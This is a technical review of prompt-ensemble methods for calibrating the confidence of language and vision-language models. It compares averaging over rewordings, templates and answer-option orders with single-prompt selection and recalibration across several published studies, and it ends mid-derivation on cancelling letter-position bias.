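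The gains were uneven. On marketing questions, where the model was already well calibrated, averaging raised ECE from 0.037 to 0.047. On nutrition questions it lowered ECE from 0.117 to 0.086, but accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. With 100 questions per dataset, such differences could be partly due to chance. Rewordings that changed a question's meaning could also have lowered accuracy somewhat. The same model wrote the rewordings and answered them.

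Hua and colleagues make two claims that their results don't fully support. They say that averaging with temperature scaling cuts ECE by more than 70% consistently across the datasets. Pooled ECE fell by 72%, but the reduction on individual datasets ranged from zero for marketing to 79% for nutrition. They also say that the average is better calibrated than each separate rewording, but they report no scores for separate rewordings, so readers can't check whether the best one matched the average. Nor do they say how many rewordings they used.

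### Maximum, mean or vote

How prompts are combined can matter as much as the prompts themselves. In *On Task Performance and Model Calibration with Supervised and Self-Ensembled In-Context Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining them, using Flan-T5, a fairly small Google model. They wrote four templates by hand for each classification task. In some runs the prompt also included a few solved examples, a technique called in-context learning, which let them vary the examples too.

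The mean rule averages each answer's probability across the prompts. The maximum rule takes each answer's highest probability under any prompt, then rescales these values to sum to one. If one prompt gives "yes" 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the highest values are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The mean for "yes" would be 0.75, so the maximum rule is less confident here. The voting rule selects the answer with the highest total probability, then averages over only the prompts that chose it.

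The table shows ECE on two of the tasks, which were to classify political manifestos and to detect hate speech.

| Task and what varied | Single prompt | Maximum | Mean | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, templates, no examples | 0.432 | 0.262 | 0.335 | 0.437 |
| Manifestos, templates, with examples | 0.476 | 0.268 | 0.366 | 0.472 |
| Manifestos, choice of examples | 0.476 | 0.415 | 0.465 | 0.469 |
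| Hate speech, templates, no examples | 0.318 | 0.269 | 0.302 | 0.320 |
| Hate speech, templates, with examples | 0.271 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.275 |
| Hate speech, choice of examples | 0.271 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.269 |

Voting barely changed ECE, which makes sense because it leaves out the prompts that disagreed, which would have lowered the confidence. The maximum did best throughout, probably because the model was very overconfident and this rule flattens the probabilities most. The same flattening would make a well-calibrated model underconfident, so this is a weak reason to prefer the maximum in general. Li and colleagues' headline figure, an average ECE reduction of 43%, is close to what the maximum achieved in its best configurations, while the mean achieved less.

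Averaging over templates helped much more than averaging over examples. With examples in the prompt, averaging over four templates reduced ECE by 23% on manifestos and 13% on hate speech, while averaging over 20 sets of examples reduced it by about 2% on both. Averaging over templates changed the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by less than two points.

These ECE figures may be unreliable. On SST-2, Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.915 alongside an accuracy of 95.2% and a log loss of 0.135. SST-2 has two possible answers, so the chosen one should have a probability of at least 0.5, which limits ECE at that accuracy to about 0.52. Something is wrong with the reported figure, and the same calculation may have affected the ECE figures for the other tasks.

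### Accuracy and the luck of the template

Averaging can raise accuracy much more when a poor template would ruin the result. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested 21 models on four classification tasks. They combined different labels, phrases and separators to make 216 possible templates for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other tasks. They measured accuracy and how much it varied, but not calibration.

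With two solved examples in the prompt and a single template, Llama 2 70B had an average accuracy of 83% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Averaging the probabilities over five templates raised accuracy to 95% and cut the standard deviation to 1 point. Accuracy rose from 79% to 93% for Falcon 40B and from 77% to 81% for Falcon 7B. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates. Voronov and colleagues also tried voting, which did poorly on tasks with many classes.

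This comparison is again with a typical template, not the best one. Given a standard deviation of 14 points, some single templates probably did as well as the average of five, but it would be hard to know which ones in advance. Voronov and colleagues ranked 30 templates for each model and compared the top tens of pairs of models. Only a few pairs had an overlap above 0.5, measured as the number of shared templates divided by the number of distinct templates across both lists. Two random top tens would overlap by about 0.2. Even models from the same family often had different best templates, so a user can't safely copy the best template from someone else's experiment. Averaging reduces the risk that a user without labels will rely on a bad template.

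The calibration experiments do not show accuracy gains on this scale. Accuracy was steady for Cox and colleagues and fell by two points for Hua and colleagues. Both groups reworded clear questions, while Voronov and colleagues sampled formats at random, including some that reduced strong models to guessing, so averaging presumably had more errors to correct in their experiments.

### Twenty rewordings of a robot's instructions

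The most detailed recent experiment is in Thomas Zollo and Richard Zemel's *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot commands as a series of tokens. Zollo and Zemel measured confidence just before the robot's first movement, as the mean probability of the chosen tokens, and compared it with how often the robot completed the task. They ran 500 trials in each task suite of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

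GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction. For example, "Pick up the black bowl" might become "Lift the black bowl" or "Grasp the black bowl". The robot always acted on the original instruction, so averaging could not change its success rate. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for the original instruction to the result averaged over the rewordings.

| Model and task suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
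|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 → 0.053 | 0.150 → 0.145 | 0.533 → 0.477 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 → 0.036 | 0.108 → 0.105 | 0.401 → 0.361 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 → 0.116 | 0.207 → 0.197 | 0.707 → 0.620 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 → 0.092 | 0.105 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.376 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 → 0.157 | 0.064 → 0.064 | 0.282 → 0.262 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 → 0.114 | 0.134 → 0.134 | 0.625 → 0.583 |

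OpenVLA's ECE fell by 24% to 40%, and by 10% to 29% in compressed versions of the model. ECE changed much less for the other three models, although log loss improved for all of them.

UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162. The rest must be underconfidence, which averaging is not expected to correct. Giving every trial the suite's overall success rate as its confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.142 for OpenVLA on Spatial and 0.027 for UniVLA, both better than the prompt average. Counting the compressed models, this constant forecast would have scored better in nine of the 12 settings. A user without labels wouldn't know the success rate, but the comparison shows how much miscalibration remained.

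Zollo and Zemel also tested how much the results depended on the rewordings. They averaged over 1, 5, 10 or 20 rewordings, drawing the smaller sets at random 1,000 times. Calibration error generally fell as the number of rewordings grew. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new rewordings from two other prompts. Both prompts required the words "pick" and "place", and one also asked for changes as minor as possible. For OpenVLA, averaging over any of the three sets of rewordings gave lower ECE and log loss than the original instruction in every suite. For the other models, the changes in ECE were small and depended more on which rewordings were averaged.

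These tests make it unlikely that OpenVLA's gains came from a lucky set of rewordings. The baseline is always the original instruction, so the tests do not show that the average beats the best single rewording.

This average also differs from the mean probability of a single answer. Under each rewording, Zollo and Zemel recorded the model's confidence in whichever action it then preferred. If ten rewordings led to "move left" with a confidence of 0.9 and ten led to "move right" with 0.9, the average would be 0.9, but the mean probability of moving left would be only about 0.5. Disagreement about the action therefore doesn't lower this average, and such disagreement was common. OpenVLA's first movement under a rewording exactly matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, although most of the differences were small.

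So the improvement must have another source. Averaging may cancel noise in the confidence values. The models may also be less confident when an instruction differs from those in their training data, which would offset some of their overconfidence. In that case, a single unfamiliar rewording would provide part of the benefit without any averaging.

### Eleven prompts as a baseline for images

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new way to estimate confidence with seven baselines, including Zollo and Zemel's method. The researchers tested five vision-language models on about 30,500 questions covering everyday scenes, medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. GPT-5-mini paraphrased each question ten times, leaving any answer options unchanged and in the same order. Each model answered the original question and its ten paraphrases.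 For each answer, the researchers took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and then averaged the eleven results.

The table gives averages over the five models. The first five methods train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, using 20,000 questions with graded answers. The last three need no training. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

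| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR (the paper's new method) | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.786 |
| InternalInspector | 0.083 | 0.199 | 0.749 |
| P(I Know) | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.766 |
| SAPLMA | 0.122 | 0.213 | 0.729 |
| CCPS | 0.153 | 0.272 | 0.631 |
| Prompt ensemble | 0.185 | 0.261 | 0.600 |
| Stated percentage | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.656 |
| P(True) | 0.380 | 0.398 | 0.557 |

The prompt ensemble had the best ECE and Brier score of the three methods that need no training. However, it ranked answers worse than the stated percentage did, and it came last of all eight methods on a second ranking measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. It was also not well calibrated in absolute terms. Using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have produced an average Brier score of about 0.229, which is better than the ensemble's 0.261.

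AUROC varied widely between models. It was 0.73 for DeepSeek-VL2 but 0.43 for InternVL3.5, which is below chance, so InternVL3.5 tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its answers averaged 26 words, compared with 11 or fewer for the other models. In a long answer, most tokens may be predictable filler that has little to do with whether the answer is right. If that is the cause, averaging over more paraphrases would not help, because the problem is how confidence is measured.

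Khanmohammadi and colleagues average confidence across paraphrases without comparing the answers, though they describe the average as a soft check on whether the answers stay consistent. Eleven different answers with a confidence of 0.9 each would still average 0.9. The study also has no version that uses the original question alone, so it shows how the ensemble ranked against other methods but not whether averaging improved on a single prompt.

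### Prompts that suit only some questions, and paraphrases that change little

An equal-weight average can also do poorly when different prompts suit different inputs. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two generated images people would prefer, and found that standard prompt ensembles did not work well. They suggest that a prompt about lighting may work for photographs but not for abstract art. Their method uses labelled comparisons to weight the prompts separately for different kinds of image. On one benchmark, it had 36% lower ECE than the equal-weight average.

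Paraphrasing a prompt sometimes barely changes the model's probabilities. In a test with 24 scenarios in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), the probabilities stayed within a preset margin for at least 93.8% of paraphrases. The order of the evidence in the prompt had more effect. When paraphrases give similar probabilities, averaging over them can't do much to correct overconfidence.

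## Averaging compared with choosing or recalibrating one prompt

Labelled examples weaken the case for averaging. A user who has them can pick the best of several prompts, correct its confidence, and then run the model only once per question. In the most thorough comparison so far, by Weng and colleagues, this method did slightly better than a recalibrated average when the labelled examples came from the same source as the test data. On data from another source, the average usually did better. Without labels, the plain average beat nearly every individual prompt.

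### Fifteen wordings of a safety question

Weng and colleagues asked seven open-weight vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, to label inputs from two benchmarks as unsafe or safe. UnsafeBench is about the content of images and has 8,109 labelled training examples and 2,037 test examples. HoliSafe-Bench pairs images with written queries and has 4,031 test examples. About 40% of the inputs in each benchmark are unsafe.

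The researchers ran each model on each input with 15 different prompts. Five required the label alone, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed a continuation in a set format. All 15 required the first token to be U or S, so the researchers could always read the confidence at the same point.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the probability. The standard deviation of the 15 probabilities for an input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. For comparison, a probability that was 0 under half the prompts and 1 under the other half would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

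The individual prompts were also badly overconfident. For each of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, Weng and colleagues examined the prompt with the median log loss. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. With this prompt on UnsafeBench, Google's Gemma 3 was right 75% of the time but had an average confidence of 99%. Its confidence was above 90% on 94.5% of its errors.

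Averaging the 15 probabilities reduced the average log loss over the 14 cases from 1.54 for the middle prompt to 0.68. The mean had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 cases, even though the researchers used the test labels to pick that prompt. It had a lower ECE than the best prompt in ten. Jensen's inequality guarantees neither result. Most of the label-free experiments lack this comparison with the best single prompt.

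The exception on log loss was the largest Qwen model on HoliSafe-Bench, where the best prompt scored 0.666 and the mean 0.857. That model and MiniCPM-V account for all four exceptions on ECE.

The gain is as large as it is partly because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A prompt that assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the wrong label has a log loss of 9.2 for that input. If one of the other 14 prompts assigns 0.90 to the right label, the mean probability for that label is at least 0.06, so the loss is at most 2.8. An ensemble of overconfident prompts can therefore do far better than any of its members if they don't all make their confident mistakes on the same inputs.

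### A constant is a harder opponent than most prompts

The single prompts were easy to beat because their forecasts were often very bad. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693. The middle prompt did worse than that in all 14 cases, and even the best prompt did worse in eight.

A fairer comparison is with always predicting 0.403, the base rate in the UnsafeBench training set. On UnsafeBench, the mean had a lower log loss than this constant for six of the seven models, with an average of 0.624 against 0.666. On HoliSafe-Bench, the mean had a lower log loss for only two models, and its average was 0.743 against 0.685.

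The mean was still useful on HoliSafe-Bench because, for every model, it ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones more often than not, which no constant can do. But although averaging had reduced the overconfidence, the probabilities were still too extreme for the information they carried, so a user who took them at face value would have done better with the base rate.

### Thirteen ways to combine the same probabilities

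A different average might have done better. Weng and colleagues used the same saved probabilities to compare 13 rules that need no labels, six of which are in the table. A rule wins a case if it has the lowest log loss, and the last column gives each rule's average rank among the 13.

| Rule | Cases won (of 14) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the probabilities | 12 | 1.86 |
| Mean with more weight on confident prompts | 0 | 2.36 |
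| Mean without the highest and lowest probability | 1 | 3.07 |
| Mean log-odds, after giving all prompts the same centre and spread | 0 | 5.50 |
| Mean log-odds | 1 | 9.79 |
| Median probability | 0 | 11.07 |

The median does badly because a minority of prompts has little effect on it. If eight of the 15 prompts give the wrong label a probability near 1, the median is also near 1, while the other seven prompts' lower probabilities bring the mean down. The log-odds mean has a similar weakness, since a few prompts with extreme probabilities can dominate it.

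In theory, the log-odds mean is the better choice when each wording merely shifts an underlying confidence up or down. It may have done poorly because wordings don't work this way, or only because the models were overconfident, which favours whichever rule pulls probabilities furthest towards the middle. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Weng and colleagues recalibrated the plain mean but not the other rules. They also left out the maximum rule, which did best in Li and colleagues' experiments on an overconfident text model.

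### Choosing a prompt and correcting it together

Taking the plain mean of all 15 prompts worked better than using labelled data to pick the prompt with the lowest log loss on the training set. The mean had a lower log loss than the chosen prompt in all 14 cases and a lower ECE in 12. This mostly held when the researchers reweighted the test sets to make unsafe inputs rarer. With only 5% unsafe inputs, the mean's log loss was clearly lower in 12 cases. Its ECE was clearly lower in ten and clearly higher in four.

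For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3, selecting by log loss led to the same poor template, under which both models ranked safe inputs above unsafe ones more often than the reverse. Qwen had an AUROC of 0.432 on the training data and misclassified 58.7% of the inputs, compared with 30.8% under a typical prompt. But only 28.9% of its errors had confidence above 0.9, compared with about 71% under a typical prompt. Log loss penalizes confident errors so heavily that this template scored better despite causing more errors.

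Raw log loss is the wrong criterion if one is going to recalibrate anyway, because recalibration fixes excessive confidence but not poor ranking. So Weng and colleagues also chose the prompt and the correction together. They considered three corrections, as well as leaving the scores alone:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted constant, so it never moves a probability across 0.5.
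- Platt scaling also adds a fitted constant to the log-odds, so it can correct a general lean towards one label.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that may take any shape as long as it never decreases.

With 15 prompts and four options for each, there were 60 candidates. The researchers split the training set into five parts, fitted each candidate on four of them, and measured its log loss on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. They then refitted the best candidate on all 8,109 examples. They corrected the 15-prompt mean in the same way, with four candidates instead of 60.

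For Gemma 3, the joint search picked a template with a raw training log loss of 2.69, far worse than the 1.76 of the template chosen before. But the new template had the best AUROC of the 15, at 0.785. After correction, its log loss on the UnsafeBench test set was 0.521, the lowest for any of the seven models.

The table gives averages over the seven models. The researchers fitted everything on UnsafeBench and applied it unchanged to HoliSafe-Bench.

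| Method | Queries per input | UnsafeBench log loss | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench log loss | HoliSafe-Bench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant base rate | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |
| Plain mean | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One prompt, chosen and corrected together | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Corrected mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

The single corrected prompt beat the plain mean in 11 of 14 cases on each measure, using one query instead of 15. Correcting one prompt with labels therefore helped more than averaging. Hua and colleagues had found the same with an older text model, where temperature scaling alone did better than averaging alone. Weng and colleagues note that the 2023 CAPE experiments also included cases in which a tuned single prompt had a lower ECE than an untuned ensemble.

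On UnsafeBench, the single prompt had a lower log loss than the corrected mean for all seven models, by 0.020 on average. On HoliSafe-Bench, the corrected mean had the lower log loss for six of the seven, by an average of 0.029.

About half of the mean's lead on HoliSafe-Bench comes from Gemma 3, for which the mean was ahead by 0.100. Without Gemma 3, the average lead is about 0.018, close to the single prompt's lead on UnsafeBench. Allowing for sampling error, the mean was clearly ahead for four models on HoliSafe-Bench, and the single prompt was clearly ahead for six on UnsafeBench. The reversal between the two benchmarks looks real, but both leads are small compared with the improvement from correction.

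A likely reason is that a search over 60 candidates partly fits the peculiarities of one benchmark, while an average of 15 prompts depends less on any single prompt. Differences in wording may also contribute. HoliSafe-Bench pairs each query with an image, so its versions of the templates are worded slightly differently, and a correction fitted to one template's scores may not suit the scores from its counterpart. The study tests transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, so it is hard to say how general the pattern is.

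### False alarms after a change of data

Many users of a safety classifier care less about the probability itself than about blocking everything above some threshold while keeping false alarms rare. Weng and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe inputs in the UnsafeBench training set. The table shows how the same thresholds performed on the test data, again averaged over the models.

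| Method | UnsafeBench: false alarms | UnsafeBench: unsafe inputs caught | HoliSafe-Bench: false alarms | HoliSafe-Bench: unsafe inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or corrected mean | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| One prompt chosen for low log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| One prompt chosen for this target | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| One prompt, chosen and corrected together | 5.1% | 28.3% | 19.5% | 44.8% |

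Every method roughly met the target on UnsafeBench and missed it badly on HoliSafe-Bench. An operator who had allowed for one false alarm in 20 safe inputs would have got about one in six on HoliSafe-Bench. These figures are averages over models, and the models differed widely. For the mean, the false-alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%.

The plain and corrected means share a row because they lead to the same decisions. The fitted Platt correction keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold set to the same target selects the same inputs before and after correction. The correction makes the mean's probabilities more accurate but can't improve the trade-off between false alarms and detections.

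Isotonic regression can even make that trade-off coarser, because its flat steps map different scores to the same value. For the Llama model, the target was to flag 5% of safe training inputs, but the nearest usable threshold flagged 2.5%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same threshold flagged 0.6% of safe inputs and caught 5.4% of unsafe ones.

On matching data, the mean lost its advantage when the single prompt was chosen specifically for the false-alarm target. On HoliSafe-Bench, the researchers used the benchmark's labels to set every method to the same false-alarm rate. The mean then detected slightly more unsafe inputs than the prompt chosen for the target at false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, and slightly fewer at 1%.

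### Batch calibration, a correction without labels

A single prompt can also be improved without labels. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, start from the observation that a prompt often tilts a model towards one label whatever the input. They estimate this tilt by averaging each label's score over a batch of M unlabelled inputs, and subtract it:

$$\tilde{z}_y(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_y(x_i)$$

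Here $z_y(x)$ is the score of label y for input x. The method needs no extra queries, and about ten inputs are enough for a good estimate. An earlier method estimated the tilt by feeding the model an empty input such as "N/A". That estimate can be misleading when the task is to compare two texts, because "N/A" seems to follow from "N/A".

Across 13 language tasks, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%, and of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. A variant that uses labelled examples to set how much of the bias to subtract gained about one more point on PaLM 2-S. Zhou and colleagues also tried ten templates on one of the tasks. The correction helped with all ten, but good templates still did better than poor ones.

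Despite the method's name, these gains are in accuracy and don't extend to calibration in the sense used here. When Weng and colleagues applied the correction to one randomly chosen prompt, log loss improved in nine of 14 cases and ECE in only five. On average, log loss fell from 1.37 to 1.28 and ECE from 0.231 to 0.229, while the plain mean of 15 prompts had a log loss of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.136.

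Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds from each input's log-odds, which corrects a lean towards one label but not overconfidence. Suppose four inputs have log-odds of 9, 5, 1 and −3 in favour of "unsafe". Their average is 3, so batch calibration turns them into 6, 2, −2 and −6. The model no longer leans towards "unsafe", but the values are as far apart as before, and the first input still gets a probability above 0.99. Reducing overconfidence requires bringing the log-odds closer together by dividing them, as temperature scaling does. Subtracting the average also pushes the labels towards an even split, which is a mistake if one label really is rare.

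### Bayesian Prompt Ensembles

Labels can also be used to weight the prompts in an average, as Tonolini and colleagues did in Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (BayesPE).

1. They wrote one instruction by hand for each task, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase it, and drew five of the rewordings at random.
2. They ran the model with each of the five prompts on 50 labelled examples and recorded the probability it gave to each correct label.
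3. They used a standard numerical optimiser to find the weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one. This takes a second or two on an ordinary processor, because there are only five numbers to find.
4. For a new input, they ran all five prompts and took the weighted average of the probabilities.

The N weights maximise the weighted log-likelihood of the labelled answers plus the entropy of the weights. The entropy term pushes the weights towards being equal, and it has less effect as the number of labelled answers grows.

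Tonolini and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on ten text classification tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 100 experiments. They compared BayesPE with a random prompt, the equal-weight mean, and the prompt that was most accurate on the 50 labelled examples. Relative to a random prompt, the equal-weight mean reduced ECE by 20% on average, the most accurate prompt by 26%, and BayesPE by 32%. On log loss, BayesPE was best or statistically tied for best in 96 experiments, compared with 55 for the most accurate prompt and 37 for the equal-weight mean.

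So with even a small labelled set, choosing one prompt worked somewhat better than averaging without labels, and weighting the prompts worked better than either. The results for one model, MPT-30B, show how much this varied on two of the tasks, judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and sorting Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics.

| Method | Amazon log loss | Amazon ECE | Yahoo log loss | Yahoo ECE |
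|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | 0.356 | 0.069 | 4.02 | 0.462 |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.294 | 0.061 | 3.28 | 0.328 |
| Most accurate prompt | 0.292 | 0.056 | 4.51 | 0.450 |
| BayesPE | 0.267 | 0.056 | 3.22 | 0.271 |

The Yahoo results are poor in absolute terms. Giving each of the ten topics a probability of 0.1 would have produced a log loss of 2.30, better than any method in the table. On film reviews, BayesPE with the same model had a log loss of 1.20, whereas giving each class a probability of 0.5 would have produced 0.69. Weights that sum to one can favour the better prompts, but they can't correct an overconfidence that all the prompts share. Tonolini and colleagues didn't include a recalibrated prompt or a recalibrated mean among their baselines, so we can't tell from their experiments whether using the 50 labels to fit a temperature would have worked better.

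It is also unclear how much of the gain over the most accurate prompt comes from averaging. BayesPE weights prompts by log loss, and accuracy is a poor guide to log loss, as the Yahoo column shows. If one prompt's log loss is 0.1 per example lower than another's, BayesPE gives it about 150 times as much weight after 50 examples, which amounts to choosing a single prompt by log loss. When the prompts' log losses are closer, averaging does help. In an experiment on Amazon reviews with Mistral-7B and 20 candidate prompts, BayesPE had a log loss of about 0.189 with only the highest-weighted prompt. With more prompts this fell to about 0.169, compared with 0.178 for equal weights.

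Fitting the weights to very few labelled examples can increase log loss. On Yahoo Answers without solved examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B had a log loss of 2.17 with equal weights. Weights fitted to five labelled examples raised it to 2.25, and it took 90 examples to get back to 2.17. Weighting matters less when the prompts are more varied. In another test on Yahoo Answers, Tonolini and colleagues varied the solved examples and the order of the options as well as the wording. The ECE of the equal-weight mean fell from 0.092 to 0.084, while BayesPE's stayed at about 0.08.

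### Weights that depend on the image

BayesPE gives a prompt the same weight for every input. Slyman and colleagues relaxed this for GPT-4o as a judge of pairs of generated images. They first sort images into clusters, using a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar numbers. Each cluster z gets its own set of weights. A new image x belongs partly to several clusters, in proportions $p(z \mid x)$ that depend on how close it is to each, and the prediction combines them:

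$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{zi}\, p(y \mid x, t_i)$$

The test used 14,400 pairs of images for which people had stated a preference. The table gives results with ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.271 | 1.002 |
| Most accurate prompt | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.618 |
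| Equal-weight mean | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.473 |
| BayesPE | 81.0% | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.547 |
| Weights by image cluster | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.430 |

BayesPE had a lower ECE than the equal-weight mean but a clearly worse log loss. With 20 labels, it probably concentrates its weights on a few prompts without being able to pick them reliably, so it loses some of the protection against confident errors that a broad average gives. The pattern was stronger for the most accurate prompt, which beat the equal-weight mean on ECE once there were ten labelled pairs but still had a much worse log loss with 20.

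The cluster weights did best on every measure, but the clusters may not be the reason, since results were almost identical with four clusters and with 64. Slyman and colleagues also write the two objectives differently. BayesPE counts the entropy term once, while the cluster version counts it once per labelled example, which pulls the weights much harder towards equality. If two prompts have log losses of 0.50 and 0.55 per example, BayesPE gives the better one 73% of the weight after 20 examples, while the cluster formula gives it 51% for any number of examples.

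The improvement could therefore come largely from milder weighting. But Slyman and colleagues report that with many labels, most of the meaningful clusters settled on a single prompt. The formula as written wouldn't produce this, so their program may differ from the formula. They don't report running the cluster objective with a single cluster, which would resolve the question.

In a second test, they fitted the weights on pairs in which one image was an artificially degraded copy of the other, then applied those weights to pairs that differed in the age, gender or social status of the people shown. An unbiased judge should have no preference in these pairs, so its confidence should be 0.5. With ten prompts and 20 labels, the equal-weight mean came closest, at 0.66. The cluster weights gave 0.71, BayesPE 0.72, and the most accurate prompt 0.83. As with HoliSafe-Bench, using labels from one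 kind of data to weight or choose prompts worked poorly on another.

### When each choice makes sense

Without labels, the plain mean is the sensible default, and no method in these studies consistently beats it. Batch calibration is worth trying if the user can run only one query and cares mainly about accuracy. If the user knows roughly how common each answer is, using those frequencies as the probabilities may still work better than the mean.

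When the labels come from the same source as the data to be judged, a single prompt is a strong choice. It matched or beat the corrected mean for every model on UnsafeBench and needed a fifteenth of the queries. The choice of prompt should depend on performance after correction, because the prompt with the best raw log loss can be worse than chance.

Correcting the mean seems safer if the data may change, and it is also the least fragile way to use labels. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, temperature scaling and Platt scaling each improved the mean's log loss in 12 of 14 cases, by the same average amount. The same corrections applied to the prompt with the best raw log loss beat the uncorrected mean in only six of the 14.

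The number of labels this takes is less certain. Weng and colleagues used 8,109, far more than most users will have. A temperature is a single number and should need far fewer, perhaps a few dozen, but a search over 60 candidates needs enough data to tell them apart. Judging by the uncertainty in their results, confirming a difference of 0.020 in log loss, the single prompt's average lead on UnsafeBench, would take roughly 500 labelled examples not used in the fitting. With fewer, I expect the choice between a corrected prompt and a corrected mean to depend on the cost of the queries and how likely the data are to change.

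## Averaging over the order of answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes the prompt but not its meaning. If a model favours certain option letters, averaging its log-probabilities over the cyclic orders removes that preference exactly, while averaging its probabilities removes it approximately. In a November 2026 experiment on two small models, averaging over four orders cut ECE by 82% and 65%, more than averaging over wordings usually does. Order affects large current models less, especially when they reason before answering, so averaging over orders probably helps them less.

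### The same question in a different order

Reordering is less likely than paraphrasing to change a question's meaning by accident, because the wording of the question and options stays the same. But it can change the meaning of options like "all of the above" or "both A and B", which refer to other options by position.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used the cyclic orders, which need only as many runs as there are options. Other sets they tried, in which each option also appears once in each position, worked about equally well.

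Park and Lee (2026) give an example in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* where Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model chose A in all four cyclic orders, so it was right only when heat came first. In the other three orders, heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

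Averaging gives the right answer, heat. Each wrong option was in position A only once in those three orders, so its probabilities add up to at most about 0.68, compared with 1.20 for heat. Heat also had the highest probability in the original order, so it has the highest mean across all four. The model was wrong in three of the four orders, but it chose a different wrong option each time.

A preference like this could be for the letter A or for the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested which it was with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, and 1.0 when they removed the letters, so most of the preference in this model was for letters. In some other models, much of the effect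 remained without letters. The distinction hardly matters for averaging, because an option that appears in every position also gets every letter. The term "letter preference" can therefore cover both effects.

### How a letter preference cancels

Suppose a question has two options, and the model scores each option by adding one part for its content and one for its letter. On content alone, the log-odds of the first option are 1. The letter A adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option carries it.

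| | Log-odds of the first option | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First option at A | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.953 |
| First option at B | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.269 |
| Mean log-odds of the two orders | 1 | 0.731 |
| Mean probability of the two orders | 0.45 | 0.611 |

Averaging the log-odds over both orders exactly recovers the log-odds due to content, because the position preference raises an option's log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. The mean probability still favours the right option but is closer to 0.5.

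The same argument works for n options. Let $s_j$ be the content score of option j and $b_i$ the preference for letter i. In the k-th cyclic order, option j stands at letter i(j, k), and its probability satisfies

$$\log p_k(j) = s_j + b_{i(j,k)} - \log Z_k,$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in that order add up to one. Over the n cyclic orders, option j visits every letter once, so

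$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k(j) = s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log Z_k$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so rescaling the result removes them. This leaves the distribution that the model would give without any letter preference.

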